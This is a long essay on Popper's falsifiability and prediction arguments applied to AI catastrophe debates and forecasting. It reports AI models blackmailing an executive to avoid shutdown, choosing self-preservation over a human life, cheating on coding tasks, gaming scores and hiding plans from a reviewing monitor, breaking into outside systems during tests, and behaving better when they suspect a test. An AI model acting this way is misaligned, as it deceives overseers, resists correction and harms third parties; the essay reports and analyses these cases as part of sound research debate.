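Popper used the example of a caterpillar to argue that nobody can test a law on a single unique process. In the passage that Farnam Street reprints, he grants that one instance may suggest a law, and that with luck we may even guess the right one, but he says we must still test it on new instances. Entomologists can predict that a caterpillar will become a butterfly because they have seen other caterpillars do so.

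AI researchers seem much better placed than historians to test generalisations. They can train many models, run each one thousands of times on the same problem, and change one part of the training while keeping the rest fixed. A historian cannot rerun the French Revolution with cheaper bread to see whether the outcome changes. A generalisation such as "models rewarded for pleasing users will flatter them" is as testable as the law about threads.

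However, every model so far has been too weak to overpower humanity. A naturalist who had watched a million caterpillars, none of them old enough to form a chrysalis, might reasonably expect them to become larger caterpillars. Watching another million would not help, but dissecting a few might, because a caterpillar already contains small discs of tissue that later grow into wings. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks hope to find similar early signs, but they do not know what those signs would look like.

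### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering no theory that data could refute. They ask that predictions about superintelligence follow from a theory that has evidence behind it, though they agree it would be unreasonable to demand an example of an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

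Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have treated new evidence. The two were writing about alignment long before language models existed but, according to Barnett and colleagues, did not foresee these models or predict that systems with such a command of language would be easy to make friendly. When the models turned out to be mostly friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had always been compatible with this. Barnett and colleagues say that either the two reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were vague enough to fit anything.

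One possible defence is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps towards it, as with a melting ice cube. But a theory that predicts the end of a process usually predicts something about the middle too. We can predict that the ice cube will be smaller halfway through, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to point a telescope next month.

Some events are predictable even though they give no early signs. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute gives no sign that it is about to decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, less than one in a billion billion. We can be confident of this because physicists have measured the half-life on many other atoms of the same kind. A sudden catastrophe with no early signs would be predictable in the same way only if we had comparable cases, which we lack for superintelligence.

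The charge of unfalsifiability can also apply to the critics. If two theories disagree about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone but predict the same behaviour from every weaker system, no experiment on weaker systems can favour either, so it would be unfair to call only the one that predicts catastrophe untestable. Barnett and colleagues' theory does have implications for weaker systems, though. They conclude that "you do get what you train for". They argue that evolution could shape our brains only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They therefore think training an AI is more like bringing up a child, who will very probably come to think it immoral to lend money at interest if everybody around them thinks so.

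In a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to the essay, S.K. says that societies have also taught children to condemn sex outside marriage, with much less success. Upbringing evidently works better for some rules than for others, and it may work worst when a rule conflicts with something the person already wants. To be useful, either theory of training has to predict which rules an AI will keep.

### Alien drives and human drives

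Yudkowsky and Soares do think that their theory makes predictions about present systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they list cases of AI misbehaviour and say that these "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". They contrast this with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues count six lines of evidence in the supplement:

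- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a fictional scenario written by Anthropic.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
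- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour, since Hitler was human and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that such behaviour is rare. Millions of people, they argue, use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and hardly anyone has caught it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies to the last point that no existing model could survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by destroying them.

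S.K. also gives examples of drives that are harder to call human. GPT-4o developed an obsession with spirals and got users to post about it, and Claude models that talked to one another drifted into what Anthropic called spiritual bliss. But the argument about catastrophe does not depend much on whether the drives are alien. It requires a powerful AI with aims that are bad for us. As S.K. points out, Germans with ordinary human drives supported the Nazis and committed genocide. Neither side said in advance what would count as an alien drive, so each could later cite the same examples as support.

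### How much a bad result should move us

Yudkowsky and Soares give good behaviour much less weight. They argue that an AI's insistence that it is friendly is weak evidence, because developers trained it repeatedly until it said that sort of thing. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies is plotting to poison the office, which is implausible without specific evidence. The comparison is a little too favourable to AI, because we have long experience of coworkers and nobody has trained this one to bring in cookies.

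Even so, nobody can count misbehaviour in favour of a theory and give its absence no weight at all. The reason is Bayes' rule. If H₁ and H₂ are rival theories and E is an observation, then:

new odds of H₁ against H₂ = old odds × P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)

Let H₁ be the theory that current training usually leaves an AI with aims its developers did not intend, and that these aims survive correction. Let H₂ be the theory that training mostly works and developers can fix the exceptions. Suppose researchers run a set of tests, and the probability that they find some blackmail is 0.9 under H₁ and 0.8 under H₂. If they find it, the odds of H₁ over H₂ rise by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. A person who thought the theories equally likely should now give H₁ a probability of about 53%.

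If the researchers looked just as hard and found no blackmail, the factor would be 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and the same person should lower their confidence in the theory to 33%. Finding no blackmail would therefore reduce confidence a good deal, while finding it would add very little, because the rival theory also predicted blackmail.

Six independent observations of this strength would roughly double the odds, since 1.125⁶ ≈ 2.03. But the six items on the list are not independent. They come from a few companies that use similar methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose them because they were bad. Under almost any theory, we should expect some appalling conversations among many millions. We learn more from experiments that measure how often a model misbehaves, and under what conditions.

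### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares have a further reason for discounting good results. In a passage from their supplement that *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes, they write that people must align an AI before it is able to kill them or resist being aligned, and that this alignment must then carry over, on the first try, to conditions where it is able to.

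Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI that anyone can switch off and AI that could take over the world. Most technologies develop gradually, and cars and planes became safer because people tested them, noticed problems and fixed them. They place Microsoft somewhere between a tool that anyone can switch off and an agent that could take over the world, and expect AI systems to pass through the same middle region. They also imagine genetically engineering each generation of people to be smarter than the last. This might eventually produce people who could easily defeat everyone else, but there would be many intermediate stages in which to notice what was going wrong. They argue that testing and fixing already works for AI, since language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

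Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a similar objection with an analogy to dragons. They wrote that if you tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how fast they grew, because once grown they would roast you. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. That is fair, but a more ordinary example raises the same worry. A clerk might steal only when certain of not getting caught. The clerk's employer grants access to slightly larger accounts each year, and each year the auditors find nothing wrong. When the clerk gains access to an account that nobody checks, the stealing starts suddenly, even though the access grew gradually.

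So Barnett and colleagues' argument requires both gradual progress and misaligned systems that misbehave while people can still notice and survive it. This may well happen. *A non-review* allows that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. Such an attempt would warn people. But a system with a 95% chance of success would still be in a situation that no earlier system had faced.

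S.K. points to the story in AI 2027, where a company improves its models step by step and doesn't notice that one of them is misaligned, because nobody can read its reasoning. A story can show how careful iteration might fail, but it is not evidence that iteration would fail.

The gap protects the theory from refutation if its defenders use it to dismiss every success. Any test that people can run safely comes before the gap by definition, so a defender can always say that its result doesn't count. But we can also read the claim as a special case of a more general one, that what developers learn under one set of conditions often fails under another. People can test the general claim because developers cross smaller gaps all the time, from one generation of models to the next, from small models to large ones, from short conversations to long tasks, and from situations that a model classifies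 as tests to those it classifies as real.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would become more credible if lessons kept failing to carry over. If lessons kept carrying over, they would need a special reason to expect failure at the last gap. They could still argue that it is the only gap at which the AI could win, and success at smaller gaps can't entirely remove that doubt. But such success would justify some trust, just as engineers earn some trust by correctly predicting a bridge's sag at every weight so far, even though a bridge that has held ten tonnes may not hold eleven.

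### Models that think the situation is real

Anthropic's researchers have examined the gap between tests and reality. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put each of 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

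This result bears on the premise that an AI with a goal has reason to avoid being shut down. It is weaker evidence about how models normally behave, because the researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself. They also made the affair hard to miss, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers might recognise the plot and continue it.

In a second version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If a model behaves much better when it suspects a test, developers will overestimate how well it behaves elsewhere. This partly supports the claim that lessons fail to carry over. But the researchers did not assign the model's conclusions at random, so whatever led it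 to decide that a scenario was real may also have made blackmail more likely. The result also partly supports Barnett and colleagues, since the researchers found the difference by testing a model that could do no harm.

Another small gap is between single agents and teams. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a study which found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. A company that tested only single agents would learn too little about how teams behave.

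### Training away known faults

The best recent evidence for correction comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten known faults out of small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, flattery, power-seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests.

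For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests of the fault. On each test the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

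c = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Here b is the model's score before training, s is its score afterwards, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that went from 0.40 to 0.91 would get c = 0.51/0.60 = 0.85. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of c over the tests. This mean falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test, so an agent could not do well by focusing on one test and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

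For each of the ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods continued to work on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the fault in conversations where another AI tried to provoke it. For deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement, while human researchers achieved 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

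The comparison with humans favors the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to submit an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it did, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. This matters little for the argument for catastrophe, which requires faults to survive attempts to correct them. The ten faults here mostly did not. If they had resisted correction even in small models, Yudkowsky and Soares could have claimed strong support, so the opposite result must count somewhat against them.

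In the experiment, the agents' improvement extended to other tests when they trained against several tests that approached the same fault from different directions, but not when they trained against only one. Developers who want a lesson to hold in new conditions therefore seem to need varied tests, which are difficult to create if the conditions that worry them do not exist yet.

Chen and colleagues then tested a situation closer to that of a company training its next model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable and had received only part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and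 the audit covered only the ten faults. The gap in ability between the two models was also tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which meaningfully narrows the claim. The agents need a test to work against, and no test exists for a fault that nobody has thought of or that appears only in more powerful systems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

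Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research that has no such test. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and AI agents doing this work could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next system was aligned. This could happen even if the agents meant well.

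### Agents that cheat

Some of the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment also acted against instructions. Of 1,601 attempts, monitoring caught cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score through random variation. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a test, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its proposals. A few attempts involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became the method Chen and colleagues reported.

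The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught, so the true share may be higher. The agent, the reviewer and the program that confirmed the cheating all used Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The cheating supports the premise that training does not reliably instil the intended goal, because an agent that cared about making the other model safer would not enter an unchanged model in a lottery. But Barnett and colleagues also list this kind of cheating among the most plausible future risks, so it is only weak evidence for one theory over the other.

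More serious cases followed in the summer of 2026, when agents broke into outside organisations' systems during developers' tests. METR investigated one of these attacks, by OpenAI's agents, and found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. On this reading, an ordinary, narrow task was enough to make breaking into another organisation's systems look like a useful step.

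This incident is the best real example so far of the premise that AIs with very different goals have reasons to seek access and resources. It does not support the further claim that they would seek permanent power, since agents that want to understand a scoring program have no obvious use for the world after the test ends. The outcome also fits both theories. People survived, investigated and changed their precautions, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but the agents had escaped a test that was supposed to contain them.

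### Observations that would separate the theories

A test is most useful when its possible results are much more likely under one theory than the other. If a result has a probability of 0.9 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂, seeing it multiplies the odds of H₁ over H₂ by nine, a larger shift than 18 observations like the blackmail result would produce. People on both sides have described results that could come closer to this ratio.

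In a passage that S.K. quotes, the AI 2027 group says that the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason mostly in honest, readable English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Researchers can check whether a model reasons honestly before anyone builds a superintelligence, by giving it a hidden reason to choose one answer and seeing whether its written reasoning mentions that reason.

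Chen and colleagues propose another test, although they describe it as a tool for developers. They would train a program to predict the faults of the next generation of models from what people know about the present one. Researchers could train it on past generations, giving it only the information available at the time and comparing its predictions with the faults that later appeared. If the program did well for several consecutive generations, it would be much harder to argue that lessons from weaker systems fail in stronger ones. If it missed serious new faults in every generation, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim without relying on arguments about evolution or dragons.

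Barnett and colleagues themselves predict that people will observe problems in AIs of intermediate power and correct them. Suppose a model tries to copy itself out of a company's computers, and developers train it not to. If its successors also avoid trying, even when they believe nobody is watching, the correction has carried over. If they hold back only when they suspect a test, the correction has not carried over, and the forecast has failed on a system that people can still switch off.

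## Predicting what will be known in the future

Whether developers will know how to align a superintelligence by the time somebody can build one depends partly on future discoveries. Popper thought no one could predict such discoveries scientifically, and he based his most ambitious argument against historicism on this claim.

### The argument in the 1957 preface

Popper had worked out the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935. In the preface to the 1957 book, he said that they showed historicism to be a poor method without refuting it, and that he had since found a refutation. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument in full. Roughly, it runs:

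1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can do for society what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. Therefore historicists are aiming at something impossible.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept the first premise. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the premise with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control, and the starvation he predicted did not come.

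The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Popper's short defence of it was that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. Anyone who had understood in 1957 exactly how it would work would have made the discovery then.

McDonough points out that the first premise concerns human knowledge and the second only scientific knowledge. For example, governments might learn to trust one another's promises about AI, which would change history without being a scientific discovery. The mismatch is easy to fix, because scientific knowledge alone has changed history enough for the argument to work.

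The step to the conclusion is weaker, because a thing can depend heavily on unpredictable events and still be predictable. An insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash next year, but it can predict the total cost fairly well because the individual surprises largely cancel out. Discoveries also cannot change some facts about the future. For example, the number of people who turn 50 in 2070 cannot exceed the number born in 2020.

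Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only so far as new knowledge might affect them. The argument also allows conditional predictions about society. According to the same blog post, it need not rule out cliodynamics either, in which Peter Turchin and others build mathematical models of how societies change and test them on historical data. A forecaster can therefore avoid this objection by showing that the outcome does not depend on what people will learn, or by making the forecast conditional on their having specified knowledge.

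### Why a predictor cannot foresee its own results

Popper admitted that his remark about today and tomorrow was not a proof. In 1982 he published one in *The Open Universe*, meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He said the mathematician Alan Turing had suggested the technique to him around 1950. Takács traces the argument to two papers Popper published in 1950 and to Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof.

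The central idea is that predicting takes time. Suppose a computer is given all the relevant laws and its own exact state at noon, and has to deduce everything it will have printed by one o'clock. What it prints depends on the calculations it performs during that hour, including the calculation of this answer. It has to work through those same steps to deduce the result with certainty, so the answer arrives at one o'clock at the earliest, too late to be a prediction.

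A faster computer could predict the first one, but nobody would have predicted the faster one. Popper extended the result to any group of predictors that exchange information, including a whole society. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. The result would also apply to a society that contained superintelligent machines.

A related argument in Turing's style doesn't depend on speed. Suppose that a program P could always tell whether any given program would answer yes or no. We could then write a program D that runs P on D itself and gives the opposite answer:

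D answers yes if and only if P predicts that D will answer no.

P is then wrong about D, whatever it predicts, so no such P can exist.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks that such paradoxes show only the obvious fact that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it. This is a fair comment on D, which we designed to be contrary. But people sometimes act like D. McDonough remarks that capitalists learned from Marx's own books what was wrong with capitalism, which helped them prevent the revolution he predicted. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a predictor embedded in the universe it predicts from one that stands outside it. AI researchers who forecast progress in their own field are embedded in what they predict, and their colleagues read the forecasts.

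The proof rules out only a predictor that can always deduce all its future results in advance. We can still know something about future results. If we set a computer to print the digits of π, we know that it will print no letters, although we may not know any of the next thousand digits. The proof also doesn't establish how reliable an informed guess will be. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. He was wrong about his own future results, but another inventor might have guessed right.

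### Foreseeing a solution without having it

The philosopher Peter Urbach argued in a 1978 paper that none of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. The most direct objection to the argument from knowledge is that its second premise is true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, if "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then we lack it now by definition, but it doesn't follow that there will be any.

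Nobody seriously doubts that there will be new knowledge, and a Mises Wire article accepts that history will probably depend on things we do not know yet. But this expectation is a generalisation from the past, whereas Popper claimed to prove his conclusion by logic.

Mises Wire also argues that the conclusion does little to weaken the Marxists' case. Even if we cannot know every important future development, we might still know one, such as the end of capitalism. Popper could reply that, for any given development, somebody might discover a way to prevent it. The Marxist would then have to explain why no discovery will prevent the end of capitalism, just as someone who says that AI will destroy humanity has to explain why nobody will learn how to stop it.

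Another objection is that we can predict that people will solve a problem even if we don't yet know the solution. At the beginning of the 20th century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. A recent case is FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

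The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. If 42% of the original 50 problems were faulty and no system could score on them, about 29 sound problems would remain, and the best system of July 2025 solved at most three of those, or about 10%.

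Someone who predicted in July 2025 that AI systems would solve nearly all these problems by the autumn of 2026 would have been right, even if they could not solve one themselves. This is an easy case in one respect, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers. But nobody knew in July 2025 how to build a system that could find them, so the prediction would still have been about knowledge that people did not yet have.

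A forecast can be true without being scientific. In July 2025 a forecaster could extend the trend in test scores, but had no law from which to derive next year's score. The example shows that people can say true and specific things about future discoveries, but it does not refute Popper's claim that nobody can derive such discoveries.

The test is also a poor guide to whether people will solve alignment, because its problems were chosen to have definite answers that a program could check. Nobody knows whether alignment has a solution of the kind developers want, and there is no agreed way to recognise one. Even in mathematics, people have looked for things that do not exist. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists.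 That proof settled Hilbert's question, but a proof that alignment has no solution would be very bad news.

### Deutsch on prophecy and pessimism

The physicist David Deutsch turned Popper's argument into a case against pessimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a statement about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, one whose details are hard to change without spoiling it, and a prophecy if the speaker claims to know what nobody can know yet. Deutsch thinks that when new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation can give us even its probability. This claim is bolder than any in Popper's preface, where he does not mention probabilities.

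Deutsch thinks that prophecy is biased towards pessimism, because we can often foresee a problem but not a solution that nobody has invented yet. He recalls a colleague who worried that the world would run out of colour televisions. The screens of the time needed the element europium to make red light, and there was only enough of it for a few hundred million more sets. Manufacturers later switched to flat screens that worked differently.

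The bias can also go the other way, because we cannot see undiscovered problems either. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930, the compounds seemed unusually safe replacements for poisonous refrigerants. Nobody foresaw the damage to ozone. Someone who predicted then that refrigeration would get steadily safer would have overlooked this danger because it was still undiscovered, like the solution that Deutsch's colleague overlooked.

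Deutsch also holds that problems are soluble, meaning that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. He does not promise that they will create that knowledge in time. His optimism therefore gives us a reason to look for a solution to alignment, but no basis for expecting one by a particular date.

Some of Deutsch's followers have used the argument against AI 2027. They hold that people can create explanations that are not in any past data, whereas a language model only recombines its training data. On this view, building a machine that can create explanations would require a philosophical breakthrough, and nobody can predict when that will happen. But some of these followers also predict that AI will remain a tool and will not cause lasting unemployment. Those predictions are also about what people will learn to build, so the argument applies to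 them too.

### Masrani and Daniel on climate and AI

Masrani uses Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be one of our main moral priorities. He criticises, among other work, an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of how many people might ever live. For a civilisation spread across the Milky Way, they multiply 10¹¹ centuries by 10²⁵ lives per century to get 10³⁶ lives. Masrani calls this "false linearity", the mistake of extending a trend forever, such as predicting that a child who grows a foot a year will be fifty feet tall at fifty. The label does not quite fit, because no trend leads from the present population to 10²⁵ lives per century. His argument about the growth of knowledge applies better, because whether anyone will ever live around other stars depends on technology that nobody knows how to build.

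Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected to an earlier essay in Masrani's series. According to Masrani, Daniel thought that predicting the arrival of dangerous AI was harder than predicting the climate in 2100 but was the same kind of problem. Daniel argued that forecasters use laws and trends in both cases, and that longtermists can make conditional predictions as economists do. He added that technological and economic development are also impossible to predict in Popper's sense, yet nobody concludes that we should do nothing about them.

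Masrani replies that the difference is one of kind, because climate predictions rest on laws and AI predictions only on trends. Laws do play a large part in climate science. For example, the extra heating that carbon dioxide causes is approximately:

F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre

Here C₀ is the original concentration of the gas and C the new one. Doubling the concentration gives 5.35 × ln 2 ≈ 3.7 watts per square metre. Another law, the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, implies that air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and water vapour traps heat too.

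But no law of physics gives the value of C in 2100, because it depends on how much coal, oil and gas people burn, and so partly on how cheap solar cells and batteries become. Climate scientists therefore predict the warming that would result from each of several possible courses of emissions, and do not claim to know which course people will take.

Daniel is therefore right that an unconditional forecast of the climate in 2100 depends on future knowledge, just as a forecast about AI does. Masrani partly concedes this in an appendix, saying that missing information makes many climate predictions for 80 or 100 years ahead practically meaningless. But Masrani is right that climate scientists can use tested laws connecting emissions to warming, whereas nobody has a comparable law connecting superintelligence to catastrophe.

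Masrani goes too far when he calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a "completely nonsensical" prediction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do nearly all the mental work people can. The prediction makes sense and may well come true, even if nobody can derive it. If future knowledge is unpredictable, Masrani also has no scientific grounds for saying that AGI will not arrive within 50 years.

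### Will anyone solve alignment in time?

Alignment is solved "in time" if T_A, the date on which somebody learns how to align a superintelligence, comes before T_S, the date on which somebody first builds one. Optimists say that it will, and pessimists say that it will not. Both are predicting the order of events that depend on future discoveries. The dates are also not independent, because a better understanding of how networks learn could bring both closer.

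Popper's short defence of his second premise does not apply equally to the two sides. Anyone who could describe the solution to alignment today would already have it, but someone could know without contradiction that nobody will ever find one. For example, we know that nobody will find a way to divide every angle into three equal parts with only an unmarked ruler and compass, because Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that it is impossible.

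Pessimists about alignment have no such proof, so they have to argue that nobody will think of a solution before T_S. Predictions of this kind have sometimes failed quickly. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as moonshine, and that same month Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Pessimism is much safer over short periods, since people need time to test and apply a new idea. It would be reasonable to bet heavily against anyone solving alignment within a week, but the further away T_S is, the more discoveries a pessimist has to rule out.

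Optimists face the same difficulty. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to notice and correct the faults of increasingly powerful systems, which is a prediction about what developers will learn. They can cite many past corrections, but no known law implies that the next fault will be as easy to find as the last one.

People disagree about how much a prediction that superintelligence will arrive by a given year depends on future knowledge. If developers could build it with present methods and more chips, a forecaster would need premises about money and electricity but few about discoveries, and Popper's argument would hardly apply. If building it takes a breakthrough, the argument applies in full. Critics who cite Popper against such dates usually assume that a breakthrough is needed, which they have to establish separately. Even if they establish this, they cannot infer that superintelligence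 is far away, because an unpredictable breakthrough might come next year.

Yudkowsky and Soares's full thesis largely avoids the problem because it stipulates what developers know, so no one has to predict it. A more general conditional about a superintelligence built "without solved alignment" also largely avoids the problem, if the speaker has said what would count as solving alignment.

The thesis still depends on future knowledge in one way, because people might learn something useful after the superintelligence exists. A team that found a way to disable it in its first week could save everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the superintelligence would also be learning, and much faster. This answer requires them to judge who would make more discoveries, but not to foresee any particular one. They could also add to their condition that nobody finds a defence in time, but this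 would weaken the thesis considerably, because they and their critics disagree partly about whether anyone could find one.

Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know what year superintelligence will arrive, or that the world will certainly end on its present course. It is no reason to think the danger is small, and it counts equally against critics' own assurances that developers will solve alignment in time. To dispute the claim that a superintelligence built with today's knowledge would kill everyone, critics need a different objection, such as the lack of a tested law about which goals training produces.

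## Probability estimates made without a law

Some people forecast well without any law. After reading the news and looking at how long others in similar trouble lasted, a skilled forecaster might judge that a certain prime minister has an 85% chance of still being in office in six months. In Popper's division, this forecast counts as a prophecy because it wasn't derived from a tested conditional prediction. Yet people who make hundreds of such forecasts can be right about as often as they expect, and this is the most serious challenge to the division.

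### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give an 85% probability happen about 85% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. Someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A better forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the others, and is also calibrated.

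The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards calibration and also the ability to tell rainy days from dry ones. For a yes-or-no question it is:

B = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Over many days, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, while the better one averages 0.09. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

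A long record of good scores gives us something close to the tested conditional that Popper asked for: if this forecaster gives an event of a certain kind an 85% probability, it will happen about 85% of the time. This generalisation is about the forecaster rather than the events, but we can test it on new questions, and it gives us a reason to trust the next forecast that we wouldn't have if the forecast came from a dream. Popper's division can therefore accommodate skilled forecasters, provided the next question is of the same kind as those in the record.

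### How far ahead skill extends

Much of the evidence on such estimates comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers some 20 years of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. On average the experts did little better than chance, and their accuracy fell towards chance in forecasts about five years ahead.

From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The project called its most accurate 2% or so "superforecasters". Most questions could be settled within a year, and on these the superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. But in *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that they saw no evidence that anyone could forecast anything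 beyond the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead.

The decline is steeper for some subjects than for others. In later work, Tetlock and his colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that ran for up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Both subjects change slowly, so they were easier to forecast than a technology that changes every few months would be.

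### Estimates of AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute applied these methods to human extinction. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters with good records on short-term predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups were meant to argue, compete for prizes and converge on good predictions, but they did not converge. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

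The institute now runs a standing panel, which it launched in November 2025 with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, that asked for conditional forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These forecasts have the same conditional form as Popper's boiler example, but they rest on judgement instead of a physical law.

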